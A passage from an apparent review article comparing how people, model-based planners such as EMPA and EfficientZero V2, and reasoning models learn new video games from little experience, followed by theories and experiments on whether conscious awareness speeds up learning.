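- what wins or loses the game, which is always that the number of some kind of object falls to zero.

With ten kinds of object, these rules can describe more than 3.6 × 10<sup>37</sup> different games. On Meister's measure, picking out one of them takes about 125 bits, compared with 3.6 for a card-sorting rule. EMPA doesn't have to compare whole games, because it learns each rule separately, and it can usually learn what two kinds of object do to each other from a single contact. It scores a set of rules *θ* by how well they account for what happened:

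$$p(\text{events}\mid\theta)=\begin{cases}1-\epsilon & \text{if the rules predict exactly these events}\\ \epsilon & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The constant *ε* is small. If it were 0.01, one contact would multiply the odds of a rule that fits, relative to one that doesn't, by 99. Learning this fast depends on assuming that the same contact always has the same result. When a contact's result contradicts a rule, EMPA assumes that the result depends on something the player is carrying.

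EMPA also explores by planning, working out how to bring about every kind of contact it has not yet seen. In a key-and-door game with spiders, it first watched the spiders move for several steps. It then headed for one object of each kind and learned within several dozen steps that walls block movement and spiders kill. After a few hundred steps, it had picked up the key. Because the key might let the player walk through walls or survive spiders, EMPA touched the objects again. About a hundred steps later, it had established that the key's only effect was to let the player win at the door. On the next board, where everything was in a different place, it planned a winning route immediately.

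The planner uses the most probable rules to simulate the game, and searches through imagined situations for one that wins or answers an open question. To guide the search, it gives each imagined situation a value:

$$V=R_{\text{goal}}+R_{\text{subgoal}}+R_{\text{gradient}}$$

If the game is won by collecting all the diamonds, the first term rewards having none left to collect, the second rewards each diamond collected, and the third rewards being closer to the next one. The planner also drops imagined situations that contain nothing new. When looking for a long plan, it normally examines up to 1,000 situations, and doubles the limit if it repeatedly fails to find one. It plans again when the game stops matching its predictions in a way that matters.

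### Comparing EMPA with people

Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on 90 games, which were variations on 27 basic ones, and compared it with 300 people. Twenty people played each game. The researchers told them only which keys they could use and that they should try to work out how each game worked. Every object was a plain coloured block, so nobody could recognise a key by its shape, as in some of Dubey and colleagues' altered games. The team measured learning efficiency as:

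$$\kappa=\frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{levels in the game}}\times\frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

A player who completes all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 0.005. One who completes two of the five in 100,000 steps scores 0.000008, and is therefore 625 times less efficient.

EMPA was more efficient than people on about two-thirds of the 90 games and less efficient on the rest. On 79 games, its efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs. Double DQN, an improved version of the program that played Frostbite, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. People usually finished a game within 1,000 steps, a point at which a program of this type is still moving almost at random. Double DQN also touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before learning to avoid them, while people and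 EMPA learned after only a few contacts.

People and EMPA explored in similar ways, taking short, direct paths to particular objects. Planned exploration would explain these paths in people, but a simple habit of heading for anything distinctive would produce much the same paths. Dubey and colleagues found that people have such a tendency.

EMPA was also tested with parts removed. When random actions replaced its exploration goals, it failed badly on games where the player must do several things in order before getting any reward. Removing the planner's subgoals, its preference for getting closer to them, or its method of discarding repetitive situations left it unable to complete even one level of some games. Removing several of these together made it fail more often. All these versions could still learn the rules, so knowing how a game works is not enough if the player can't work out which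 actions will win it.

These tests don't show how much experience the planner saves. A weaker planner given more computing time might eventually have found the same routes without making any more real moves. Only moves counted, as in ARC-AGI-3, so even the full version could take up to 24 hours to play a game.

### How much did the designers build in?

The strongest objection to EMPA is that it started with so much knowledge. Tsividis and colleagues expressed its rules in a subset of the Video Game Description Language, the language they had used to write the games, so the correct rules for each game were certain to have a fairly short description. EMPA also received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, along with information about which object it controlled and which were walls. In Chollet's terms, its priors were very high.

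The comparison with Double DQN therefore can't separate the benefit of planning from the benefit of having the right concepts. Tsividis and colleagues wanted to know how much a program could gain from more human-like abilities, and did not present Double DQN as a rival theory of human learning. They accept that EMPA might do worse in a world that fits its concepts less well, and suggest that other programs could acquire similar concepts through training.

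EMPA lacked people's knowledge that a game usually has only one way to win, so it sometimes kept searching for others after it had found one.

### Learning a model from scratch

Other programs have to learn their model of the world from raw experience. One is EfficientZero V2, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested on Atari games and simulated robots. It has four main networks. The first turns what is on the screen into a compact internal state, and the second predicts the next state and reward for any action. The third suggests promising actions, and the fourth estimates how much reward a state will eventually lead to.

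Before each move, the program picks several actions and imagines what would follow. It drops the weaker ones in stages so that it can examine the better ones more closely. The value of an imagined path of *H* steps is:

$$\hat V=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}\,\hat r_t+\gamma^{H}\,V(\hat s_H)$$

The first part adds up the imagined rewards, again giving less weight to distant ones. The second part is the fourth network's estimate for the state where the path ends, so the search can stop before the game is over. The program then trains the third and fourth networks on the search results, which gives later searches a better starting point. It also uses its improved model to search again from situations stored in its memory, so it can learn from the same real event more than once.

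DreamerV3, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, instead uses its model to simulate sequences of about 15 steps, and trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) on them. When it plays, it follows this policy without searching ahead.

The usual test gives each program the equivalent of two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. A score of 0 means the program did no better than random play, and 1 means it matched a human reference score.

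| Program | How it uses computation to save experience | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Practises in imagination | 1.120 | 0.490 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | Searches before each move | 1.945 | 1.090 |
| BBF | Trains a larger network repeatedly on stored experience | 2.247 | 0.917 |
| EfficientZero V2 | Searches before each move and re-searches old situations | 2.428 | 1.286 |

A few very high scores raise the means, so the medians are a better guide to a typical game. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games. On Frostbite it got only a quarter of the way from random play to the human score. That is still much better than the DQN, which had far more practice.

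BBF scores high without planning, so search is not essential for learning Atari games in two hours. Going over the same real events many times can also replace new experience. The programs differ in many other respects, so the gaps between their scores don't measure the value of search directly. A better test is to change the amount of search in one program. When Wang, Liu and colleagues had EfficientZero V2 simulate 32 steps per decision instead of 8 or 16, it did better on hard tasks such as making a four-legged robot walk. The search method also matters. With 8 simulated steps, EfficientZero V2's method still beat an older one that used 50.

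Imagined experience reduces the real experience needed because a computer can produce it without acting in the world. If a robot has 100,000 real interactions and the program imagines 32 states before each, it imagines 3.2 million states in total. Imagining them uses electricity and chips, while real interactions take time and may damage the robot. Beyond some point, imagining more states evidently helps little. On a set of simulated robot tasks, another planner, TD-MPC2, imagined 9,216 states per decision and scored 741 on average, compared with 723 for EfficientZero V2, which imagined 32.

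Imagined experience is also only as accurate as the model that produces it. Planning with the model can reveal the consequences of what it has already learned, but can't supply facts it lacks. Errors also accumulate over longer paths. If each predicted step has a 95% chance of being right, a five-step path will be entirely right 77% of the time, but a 15-step path only 46% of the time. Early in training, and when learning from recent events, EfficientZero V2 therefore relies on rewards it has actually received. It uses imagined values mainly for older events.

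### Reasoning models play the same games

Large reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before acting, start with a great deal of general knowledge and don't need a designer to supply the concepts for each game. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of these models, five from the Qwen 3.5 family and three from DeepSeek, with people, EMPA, Double DQN and EfficientZero V2 on games of the same type.

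The human results came from *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning* (Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues, 2023), in which 32 people learned the games in a brain scanner. Each person played six games with nine levels each, spending 60 seconds on every level whether or not they won. Later levels introduced new rules. The models received text giving the colour and position of each object, the score and what the player was carrying, along with some general advice about grid games and discovering rules. All their earlier observations, actions and reasoning stayed in their context.

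Botos and colleagues mainly measured how many steps a player needed to win a level for the first time. They took logarithms of these numbers and calculated how far each program's distribution would have to shift to match the human one. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched people best, with a distance of 0.28. EMPA's distance was 0.49, and all but one of the reasoning models were closer to people than EMPA was. Double DQN's distance was 3.07, and EfficientZero V2's was 3.22, counting the simpler levels on which it warmed up. Assuming natural logarithms, a distance of 0.28 means that step counts typically differed from human ones by a factor of about 1.3, compared with about 1.6 for a distance of 0.49 and about 20 for a distance of 3.

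These distances cover only the levels that the player won, so a model that wins a few easy levels quickly and fails the rest can look very human-like. The smallest Qwen model solved 11% of levels, compared with 65% for DeepSeek V3.2, the most successful model. V4-Pro had the most human-like discovery times but was not among the top three by levels solved. People solved 75%, EMPA 64% and Double DQN 28%.

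The percentages are not quite comparable either. People moved on after a minute even if they had failed, while a model had to win a level twice in a row before it could try the next. A model stuck on the second level scored nothing for the remaining seven, even if it could have solved some of them, so the 65% may understate how close the best model came to people.

The reasoning models also differed from people after their first win. When winning the same level again, people typically took 32 steps and EMPA took 34, while the reasoning models took between 45 and 88. The smaller reasoning models often repeated their first winning route exactly, including detours. For example, a model that had gone to the door, then the key, then back to the door would do so again, even after writing that it could go straight to the key. This happened less in the larger Qwen models and hardly at all in the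 DeepSeek models.

### Switching off written reasoning

The models' written reasoning looks a lot like planning. In one game, DeepSeek V3.2 began with about 12,000 characters of reasoning, mostly about which object it controlled. It moved up, saw that the dark blue square had moved up too, and concluded that this square was the player. It calculated that the green square was 8 steps away and the orange one 15, and decided to visit green first. After its first win, it worked out that it should carry orange to green, and planned that route for its next attempt. In another game, its reasoning was long at the start of each attempt and after surprising events, and short while it carried out a plan.

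Botos and colleagues tested whether the reasoning mattered by switching it off and leaving only the earlier observations and actions in the context. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 65% of levels to 18%, and the largest Qwen model fell from 55% to 19%. Across all eight models, scores ranged from 11% to 65% with reasoning and from 13% to 31% without it. The researchers call this a uniform collapse, but the model that scored 11% with reasoning must have done slightly better without it, since no model then scored below 13%.

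This is strong evidence that the better models used their written reasoning to learn the games, rather than just to describe decisions they would have made anyway. It is weaker evidence for planning in particular, because the models also used it to identify the player, propose rules, explain deaths and store conclusions for later turns. The test removed all of this at once, and a model with no record of what killed it would do badly even if it could still plan.

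Giving a model the correct rules and comparing its play with and without reasoning could separate these contributions. If it still did much worse without reasoning, it would need reasoning for something other than discovering the rules, probably for finding routes. Written reasoning may also matter less to stronger models. When GPT-6 Astra kept its full history, it did almost as well on ARC-AGI-3 without private reasoning as with it, although it could also keep symbolic notes.

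### Rules and game states in the brain

Tomov and colleagues used EMPA to look for similar rules in people's brains. They found evidence that activity in the prefrontal cortex represented the rules a player had learned. When a player had to revise those rules, signals of this appeared in the prefrontal cortex and in visual regions further back, and the representation of the rules briefly strengthened. Information seemed to flow from the prefrontal regions to the visual ones. Tomov and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex uses its rules to predict what the player will see, and that errors in these predictions lead the brain to revise them.

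If this is right, the prefrontal cortex holds the kind of model a planner needs. But the evidence is correlational, and a later analysis makes it look less secure. Botos and colleagues used a numerical code for EMPA's rules to predict brain activity in 21 of the same people. In line with the original result, the code predicted activity better than Double DQN did in 19 of 23 regions. However, the correlations between predicted and actual activity were below 0.01, and after correction for multiple comparisons, little remained significant except small areas of visual cortex. This analysis tested the rules and not the moments when people revised them, so it doesn't affect the findings about revision.

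The reasoning models' internal activity predicted the brain scans much better than the older programs did. Its strongest correlations were about 0.07 to 0.10, in visual areas, while the best older program stayed below 0.015. Models with random weights did far worse than trained ones, so the match came from what the models had learned. The match was modest, since a correlation of 0.10 accounts for 1% of the variation in the signal. But brain scans are noisy, and nobody knows how high a correlation a perfect model could reach on these games.

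Botos and colleagues conclude that the match reflects how the models represent the current state of the game, not how they plan. Telling a model the rules in advance or cutting its record of the game in half made little difference to the match, but shuffling the order of events greatly weakened it. The model with the best match was not the best player.

The study's design made this conclusion almost unavoidable. The researchers showed each model what the person saw, recorded the model's activity before it wrote anything, and cleared its context for the next step. The model had no opportunity to reason or plan in writing, so the results can't show whether people's brains were planning. But a good description of the present situation was enough to predict some brain activity, including in frontal areas, so prefrontal activity during a game is weak evidence of planning.

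Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models*, came closer to testing reasoning on the same scans. They gave models that can process images either no instructions or a request to analyse the game and recommend an action. The request improved the match with brain activity, and the improvement was about 2 to 2.5 times as large in frontal, parietal and movement-planning regions as in early visual areas. But in a Qwen 3.5 model that writes out its reasoning, the model's activity tended to match brain activity less well during the reasoning than during the answer. People may plan without producing anything like the model's sentences, or they may plan at different moments. Either way, the result doesn't support treating a model's written reasoning as a record of how people think.

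### The model, the search or the reasoning?

EMPA and EfficientZero V2 both search ahead using a model of the game. On the games in *Reason to Play*, EMPA learned at close to human speed, but EfficientZero V2 was no closer to people than Double DQN, which doesn't search. Search alone evidently doesn't make a learner fast. EMPA began with concepts such as "pick up" and "chase", so it could learn a rule from one contact, while EfficientZero V2 had to learn how objects behave from thousands of examples. EfficientZero V2 also had less help in other ways, but the difference is so large that the starting concepts probably explain much of it. A model of the world saves the most experience when the learner can build it from very few observations.

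Search helps most when a player has to do several things in the right order before getting any reward, as with the key and the door. It can also save experience while the rules are still unclear, by finding a way to reach the object that would reveal the most about them. Where rewards are frequent, habits and repeated training on old experience can provide much of the same saving, as BBF's scores suggest.

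Many current language models seem to use written reasoning to build a model of a game and search it, but EMPA does both without writing anything. Explicit planning therefore reduces the experience some machines need, provided they have a good model to plan with. People may benefit in the same way, but their speed on these games could also come mainly from learning the rules quickly and then finding short, obvious routes. Researchers could test this by teaching players the rules in advance and then giving them too little time between moves to look ahead.

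## Why might conscious access speed up learning?

Programs such as EMPA plan without anything most people would call consciousness, so planning can reduce how much experience a learner needs even without it. Researchers who think consciousness matters for human learning often start from the fact that people can consciously access only a little information at a time. This limit could help because a learner that considers only a few things at once has fewer explanations to test. Other proposals concern what the brain does with that information, such as sharing it between regions or using it to imagine events.

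### Fewer possibilities to search

Suppose a machine has ten lights, each on or off, and two buttons. The left button pays out when the third light is on and the right button pays out when it is off, but the player doesn't know this. A player who treats every pattern of lights as a separate situation has 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, situations to learn. A player who assumes that one light determines which button pays out has only 20 rules to consider, two for each light. Each trial can rule out about half of the remaining rules, so five well-chosen patterns are enough to find the right one, and the player then only has to check whether the third light is on or off.

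The second player learns faster only if the assumption is correct. If the outcome depends on the third and seventh lights together, that player will never find a rule that always works.

Cortese, De Martino and Kawato (2018), in *The neural and cognitive architecture for learning from a small sample*, propose that the brain shrinks problems in much this way. They begin with a result from learning theory about a learner's error on new cases:

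$$e\propto\frac{d}{2n}$$

Here *d* is the number of quantities the learner can adjust independently and *n* is the number of examples. If each of the brain's 10<sup>11</sup> neurons counts as one quantity, 100 examples give a ratio of 500 million, so learning is hopeless. With only 20 quantities, the ratio is 0.1.

Kawato and Cortese (2021), in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, apply the same reasoning to one small zone of the cerebellum, which has at least a billion adjustable synapses. If this zone needed one example per synapse and received one every second, learning would take more than thirty years. But they acknowledge that newer estimates, prompted by the success of deep learning, give a much weaker limit. The brain's size therefore doesn't prove that it must shrink a problem before learning, although doing so could still reduce the number of examples needed.

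In the 2018 proposal, many loops of cells connect the cortex with the basal ganglia, deep in the brain. These loops represent a task in different ways at once. They compete, and the one with the smallest reward prediction errors suppresses the others. Attention and memory select useful features, while concepts combine many features into a few. Metacognition helps because the brain's confidence in a representation is a clue to whether that representation is relevant.

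Consciousness comes in late, after an early search that is mostly unconscious. A conscious rule is a "maximally abstract summary" that may emerge as learning progresses. It could make the next similar problem easier, but it can't have caused the learning that produced it. Cortese and colleagues say the computational advantage of consciousness itself is still an open question.

The evidence is stronger for metacognition. Kawato and Cortese describe an experiment in which the better of two choices depended on the person's own brain activity between trials. A program sorted this activity into two states using about 200 points in a brain scan. The participants did not know what the right choice depended on but learned to choose well within several hundred trials. Those who were better at judging their own accuracy on a visual task also learned to choose better. Over three days, confidence signals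 in the prefrontal cortex became more closely linked to prediction errors in the basal ganglia.

These are correlations, so metacognition may accompany good learning without causing it. Several hundred trials is also a lot for few-shot learning. Since the participants didn't know what they were learning from, conscious knowledge of the rule was apparently unnecessary.

A later study, *Value signals guide abstraction during learning* (Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021), looked at abstraction more directly. Volunteers in a scanner learned rules based on simple visual features. As they learned, they relied more on high-value abstract representations, made better choices and became more confident. In this account, the brain builds abstractions by learning which features are valuable, and it could do this with or without awareness.

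### A deliberately narrow mind

Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, turned the narrowness of conscious thought into a design for AI. The design has a large unconscious state, *h*, and a very small conscious one, *c*:

$$h_t=F(s_t,h_{t-1}),\qquad c_t=C(h_t,c_{t-1},z_t)$$

The network *F* combines the latest observation, *s*, with what came before to produce *h*. The network *C* then selects a few elements of *h* for attention, based partly on the previous thought. Random noise, *z*, varies the selection, which helps the agent explore different plans and interpretations.

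The prior is the assumption that a few well-chosen variables can make a true or useful statement about the world. For example, it is often easy to predict whether a pile of blocks will fall, but very hard to predict where each block will land. Limiting a network to statements with so few variables pushes it to learn variables that are individually meaningful. Another network, the verifier, checks earlier thoughts against what happened later.

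The weakest step in Bengio's proposal is deciding what to attend to. An agent that only tried to predict correctly would attend to trivially predictable things, such as a wall staying where it is. Bengio leaves this problem open but suggests that the agent should ultimately learn what to attend to from its rewards. But rewards are scarce when the agent has only a few examples, so it would need to have learned what to attend to on earlier tasks. The proposal therefore still relies on something like meta-learning.

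Bengio's 2017 paper reports no experiments and sets aside what consciousness feels like. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) traces a later version of his proposal partly to Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1 thinking (fast and automatic) and System 2 thinking (slow and deliberate). In that version, Bengio argues that typical System 2 tasks require a series of conscious steps, and that "by this definition" System 2 abilities are closely related to consciousness. This makes the connection partly a matter of definition.

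### A planner with a bottleneck

*A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a program built on these ideas by a team that Bengio co-led. The program has to reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid without stepping in lava. It treats each of the 64 squares as an object. For each action it considers, it selects a few objects, usually eight, predicts how they will change and updates its picture of the whole grid with those changes. It imagines up to five steps before each move.

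To predict the result of stepping forward, the program mainly needs its own location and what is in front of it, and the other squares are distractions. Considering only eight objects also saves computation. Comparing all 64 objects with each other takes 64 × 64, or 4,096, comparisons, while comparing all 64 with a selected eight takes 512.

The team called this program "conscious" and a similar planner without the bottleneck "unconscious". Each program trained for 2.5 million interactions, with a new layout in every game. The team then fixed the weights and tested both programs on layouts that were rotated by 90 degrees and had less lava than in training, the same amount, or more.

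The two planners and a model-free program did not differ significantly on the training layouts, but the planner with the bottleneck consistently did best on the rotated ones. It also did better in other versions of the task, including one with distracting colours and one in which it had to fetch a key to open a chest. As the grid grew, its performance fell more slowly than that of the planner without a bottleneck.

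The team also varied the design:

- Bottlenecks of four and eight objects did best, ahead of two and 16. All four sizes beat having no bottleneck.
- The program did better when it ignored everything outside its selection than when it gave every object at least a little weight.
- Five imagined steps worked best in the one setting where the team compared different numbers. With too few, planning adds little, and with too many, errors build up.
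- When the rotated layouts made its estimates of value unreliable, the program did better by exploring imagined paths at random than by following those estimates.

Another program used a perfect copy of the game to generate extra practice during training. It did fairly well on the training layouts but no better than the model-free program on the rotated ones. Imagined practice therefore didn't replace looking ahead when choosing an action, at least in these games.

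The experiment is better evidence for transfer than for faster learning. The bottleneck didn't noticeably shorten training, and the program learned nothing during the tests. Transfer can still reduce the number of examples needed, because a skill that works in a new place doesn't have to be learned again. But the program needed millions of interactions to learn a skill that a person could probably pick up in a few games, and the team tested it only on simple grids.

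The results for different sizes also complicate the idea that people learn better when the mind holds less at once. Cantlon and Piantadosi instead attribute people's speed to greater capacity. The two ideas are compatible if the best size is large enough to hold the relevant variables but small enough to leave out most other information. That size would depend on the task. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, did far better on unfamiliar games with a full record than with only its notes, though it may have attended to only a little of the record at a time.

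Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describes two further developments. The first is Skipper, a program that also breaks a long task into smaller ones and plans a route through them. The second is a component that checks whether a target the planner generates can be reached. Without it, many planning programs accept whatever targets they generate and waste computation on impossible ones. Adding the component significantly improved several kinds of planner.

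The thesis also renames the original bottleneck "spatial abstraction", meaning attention to the parts of a situation that matter for the current intention. Zhao still regards this as a computational description of one kind of consciousness, but the new name shows that researchers can describe and test the mechanism without mentioning consciousness.

### Sharing, simulating and steering

Juliani and colleagues discuss three theories of what conscious access is for. They adopt Chollet's definition of intelligence, so a function of consciousness contributes to intelligence if it helps someone acquire new skills from little experience.

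According to global workspace theory, specialised parts of the brain share information through a common workspace with limited room. Attention controls what enters, and working memory keeps it there. Someone facing a new task could therefore combine a sight, a memory and a movement they had never combined before. In some experiments, information reached awareness only when it triggered enough activity in the prefrontal region, after which the brain shared it widely. These experiments are evidence about what makes information conscious, but they don't show that sharing information this way makes learning faster.

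Information generation theory holds that people are aware of what the brain's model of the world produces, not of raw sensory signals. The same model can simulate events that aren't happening, so a person can practise in imagination. The theory draws on the case of a person with brain damage who could post a card through a slot without being able to report seeing the slot. The person failed when the slot was hidden before the attempt. This suggests that awareness is linked to maintaining a model of things no longer visible. But the task tested memory over a short delay, and the damage may have affected memory and awareness separately.

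In attention schema theory, the brain has a simplified model of its own attention, and awareness is the content of that model. Someone looking at an apple represents both the apple and the fact of looking at it. With such a model, a learner could redirect attention when a new task requires it. The theory's supporters point to cases in which attending to something changes people's behaviour even though they aren't aware of it. Those cases help separate awareness from attention, but they also suggest that some of attention's effects don't require awareness. Juliani and colleagues add that the theory doesn't clearly specify a mechanism for self-awareness.

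### From experience to mental time travel

Juliani and colleagues combine the three theories to explain mental time travel, the psychologist Endel Tulving's term for projecting oneself into a past or future event. The person takes part in the imagined event and knows that it is imagined. This requires a model to generate events, a workspace to hold the relevant parts and an awareness of one's own attention. They place it at the top of a ladder with four levels:

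| Level | What the learner can use | Example in animals | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct experience | What is happening now | Learning from the present attempt | Programs that learn only from their current behaviour |
| Replay | Events it has already experienced | Place cells in a resting rat repeat the order of an earlier route | The DQN, which trains on stored experience |
| Preplay | Possible events in familiar surroundings, for present needs | A rat pauses at a junction while its place cells run through possible routes | Programs that search with a learned model |
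| Mental time travel | Possible events in unfamiliar surroundings, including for future needs | People, and perhaps great apes in a basic form | None at the time of the 2022 paper |

There are no sharp boundaries between the levels, and each gives the learner more to learn from without further real experience. Someone who has never been in a rocket can imagine a flight to the Moon and notice a problem before anyone builds the rocket.

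However, replay and preplay in rats run many times faster than the original events, and Juliani and colleagues think that animals are unlikely to experience preplay consciously. If so, animals can learn from fewer real experiences by simulating events without awareness. The argument that consciousness speeds up learning then depends on what mental time travel adds to this simulation, and nobody has measured how much it reduces the number of examples needed.

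Researchers also disagree about whether only people can plan for future needs. In experiments by Mathias and Helena Osvath, published in 2008, great apes chose a tool that would get them a reward up to an hour later over a smaller reward they could have immediately. They also chose an unfamiliar tool that would do the same job. The apes may have been planning for a future need, or they may have learned to associate that type of tool with the reward, since the experimenters had already shown them how it worked. The apes could not report what they were imagining, if anything. If apes do have this ability, people's advantage over them must come from using it better or from something else.

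Juliani and colleagues suggest using mental time travel to test machines for access consciousness, much as the Turing test uses conversation to test for intelligence. A machine that could travel mentally in time in the real world would probably have access consciousness, but a machine that failed the test might still have it. They also predict that a machine unable to generate experience would need orders of magnitude more examples than one with all the components of mental time travel.

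GPT-6 Astra is a difficult case for this view. It learned most of the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people did. If it isn't capable of mental time travel, a machine can learn some new tasks quickly without that ability. If it is, it probably has access consciousness by the proposed test. We can't tell from the games which is true, because their worlds are simple and a player can win without imagining itself anywhere else.

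### Learning as the source of consciousness

A theory based on compression reverses the explanation. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Human-Like Few-Shot Learning*, propose that a learner compares things by how short a program could turn one into the other. Apart from a constant, this distance is:

$$\mathcal{E}(x,y)=\max\{K(x\mid y),\,K(y\mid x)\}$$

*K(x | y)* is the length of the shortest program that produces *x* from *y*. In 1998, Charles Bennett, Ming Li and others proved that a distance based on this length detects every similarity that any computable distance can detect, up to a constant. Nobody can calculate *K(x | y)* exactly, so practical programs approximate it with ordinary compression. With five labelled examples of each category, a method based on the file-compression program gzip classified 62.7% of Swahili texts correctly, compared with 39.6% for the language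 model BERT. A different approximation got 92.25% right on Omniglot's 20-character task, below the human score of 95.5%.

These methods don't depend on consciousness, and gzip presumably isn't conscious. Jiang and colleagues suggest instead that some aspects of consciousness are concepts that an animal learns from a few examples. An animal that can label some of its perceptions as "me" and others as "not me" could learn to tell them apart, as a child learns to tell apples from pears. This might explain how an animal acquires a concept of itself. But a simple program can sort signals into two groups without being aware of itself, so being able to label data doesn't establish awareness.

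Lengerich and Lengerich (2021), in *Executive Function*, also connect learning with labels. They suggest that executive function summarises experiences after the event, and that a stream of these summaries forms a stream of consciousness. For example, a cook whose cake has collapsed might reduce an hour of sights and smells to "I opened the oven too early", which is much easier to learn from. Their paper is a speculative research note without experiments, and they don't explain why the brain couldn't produce or use such summaries unconsciously.

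### Is consciousness doing the work?

The fact that a narrow bottleneck helps these machines apply their skills in new places doesn't show that consciousness helps people learn. Conscious thought is narrow too, but a bottleneck may be useful whether or not the information it selects is conscious, and unconscious attention in people is also selective.

Another problem is the definition of access consciousness. If it just means that information is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action, it is unsurprising that access helps with learning, because a person can't reason about a clue that isn't available for reasoning. Zhao and colleagues' program also meets part of this definition, since the selected objects guide its planning and its moves, although it can't report them. The hypothesis is informative only if it means that people learn less, or more slowly, when the same information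 influences them without reaching awareness.

None of the theories shows that feeling contributes anything. Juliani and colleagues cite the philosopher David Chalmers's thought experiment about "zombies", beings that act exactly like people but have no experiences. If such beings are possible, they would learn as fast as people do. Some researchers think feeling does have a function. Mark Solms, for example, has suggested that whether an experience feels good or bad may affect how an animal evaluates its situation. But a program can also use a number to mark an outcome as good or bad, so supporters of this idea would have to show what feeling adds beyond such a number.

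## Does fast learning require awareness?

Whether fast learning requires awareness may depend on what the learner is aware of. Someone playing an unfamiliar card game might be aware of:

- the stimulus, such as a red card on the table
- the rule, such as that red cards win
- the plan, such as keeping a red card for the last round.

The hypothesis that people learn fast by planning consciously concerns awareness of the plan, but most of the experiments test awareness of the stimulus. A player can see the card without knowing the rule, or know the rule without planning ahead.

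### Learning from cues that people don't see

In *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (2008), Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues had 20 people gamble on symbols they couldn't see. Each symbol appeared for 33 or 50 milliseconds between two patterned images, or masks, that kept people from noticing it. The player then chose between a safe response that paid nothing and a risky one that won £1, lost £1 or had no effect, depending on the symbol. During sessions of 120 trials, people began to take the risk more often after winning symbols than after losing ones. They reached 63% correct about halfway through a session and then stopped improving. In a separate test, they couldn't tell whether two masked symbols were the same or different.

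This looks like learning without awareness of the stimulus, but it was neither fast nor very successful. Pessiglione and colleagues note that people would have needed only one or two trials to learn if the symbols had been visible.

Other researchers have not found even this slow learning. In *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021) ran a more sensitive version of the task, then a second experiment that hid the images in another way and shortened the delay before the reward. Both experiments gave evidence that people had learned nothing. The entry for *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one replication, from 2023, and records it as failed.

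Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, compared visible and masked symbols directly. In each condition, people had 70 trials to learn to press a key for one symbol and not for another. Some people press often whatever they see, so the researchers used a measure that allows for this:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

*H* is the proportion of good symbols the person pressed for, and *F* is the proportion of bad ones. The function *z* converts each proportion into a distance from 50%, in standard deviations. Someone who presses for 84% of good symbols and 16% of bad ones scores about 2, while someone who presses for 60% of both scores 0.

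People scored 2.90 with visible symbols and 0.03 with masked ones. The 2008 result corresponds to about 0.7. Because the masked symbols were faint, they could stay on screen for about a quarter of a second, far longer than in 2008, without most people noticing them.

People then responded to the same symbols they had learned in plain view, now hidden by masks. They could no longer respond correctly, although they knew what each symbol meant. Skora and colleagues conclude that people need awareness both to learn such responses and to use them. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025) extended this conclusion to well-practised habits in a study of 75 people, *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*.

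However, these results also weaken the evidence that learning in particular requires awareness. If masked symbols can't guide even choices people have already learned, the masks may leave too little information for the brain to use.

### Adjusting to a cue within a few trials

Travers, Frith and Shea (2017) largely avoided this problem in *Learning Rapidly about the Relevance of Visual Cues Requires Conscious Awareness* by using cues that affected people even when masked. An arrow pointed left or right, and a target then appeared on one side of the screen. People had to press the button on that side as quickly as possible. They were slower when the arrow had pointed the wrong way, whether or not they had seen it.

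The researchers then made the arrow point to the correct side 75% of the time in one block of 100 trials and 25% of the time in another. Someone who learns this should rely on the arrows less in the 25% block. The 26 people in the analysis did so when the arrows were visible, but masked arrows influenced them about equally in both blocks.

A second experiment tested a subtler kind of learning by measuring the eye movements of 28 people. Half of them saw the arrows, and the other half were shown masked arrows. The arrows were right 50%, 69% or 88% of the time, in blocks of 33 to 38 trials. Again, only people with visible arrows adjusted to the arrows' reliability. They also relied more on an arrow if the previous one had been right, so a single trial was enough to change their behaviour. With masked arrows, the data were about 20 times as probable if people had learned nothing from the previous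 trial as if they had learned something.

This experiment is the closest match to few-shot learning among those with hidden stimuli, but it concerns awareness of the arrow, not of the rule or a plan. Travers and colleagues point out that people may have adjusted without deciding to. They don't claim that all learning requires awareness, or even that unconscious learning is impossible on this task, since it might take more trials to occur or a more sensitive measure to detect.

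The visible arrows also stayed on screen for 400 milliseconds, eight to twelve times as long as the masked ones. The longer exposure might have produced a stronger signal in the brain, and that signal might have caused both the learning and the awareness.

Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, reduced this difference by using masked symbols throughout. People still occasionally noticed a symbol, so the researchers could compare those trials with the rest. A person's heart normally slows more after bad feedback than after good feedback, but in this study it did so only when the person had noticed the symbol. Even with similar displays, though, people probably notice a symbol when their brain happens to respond to it more strongly.

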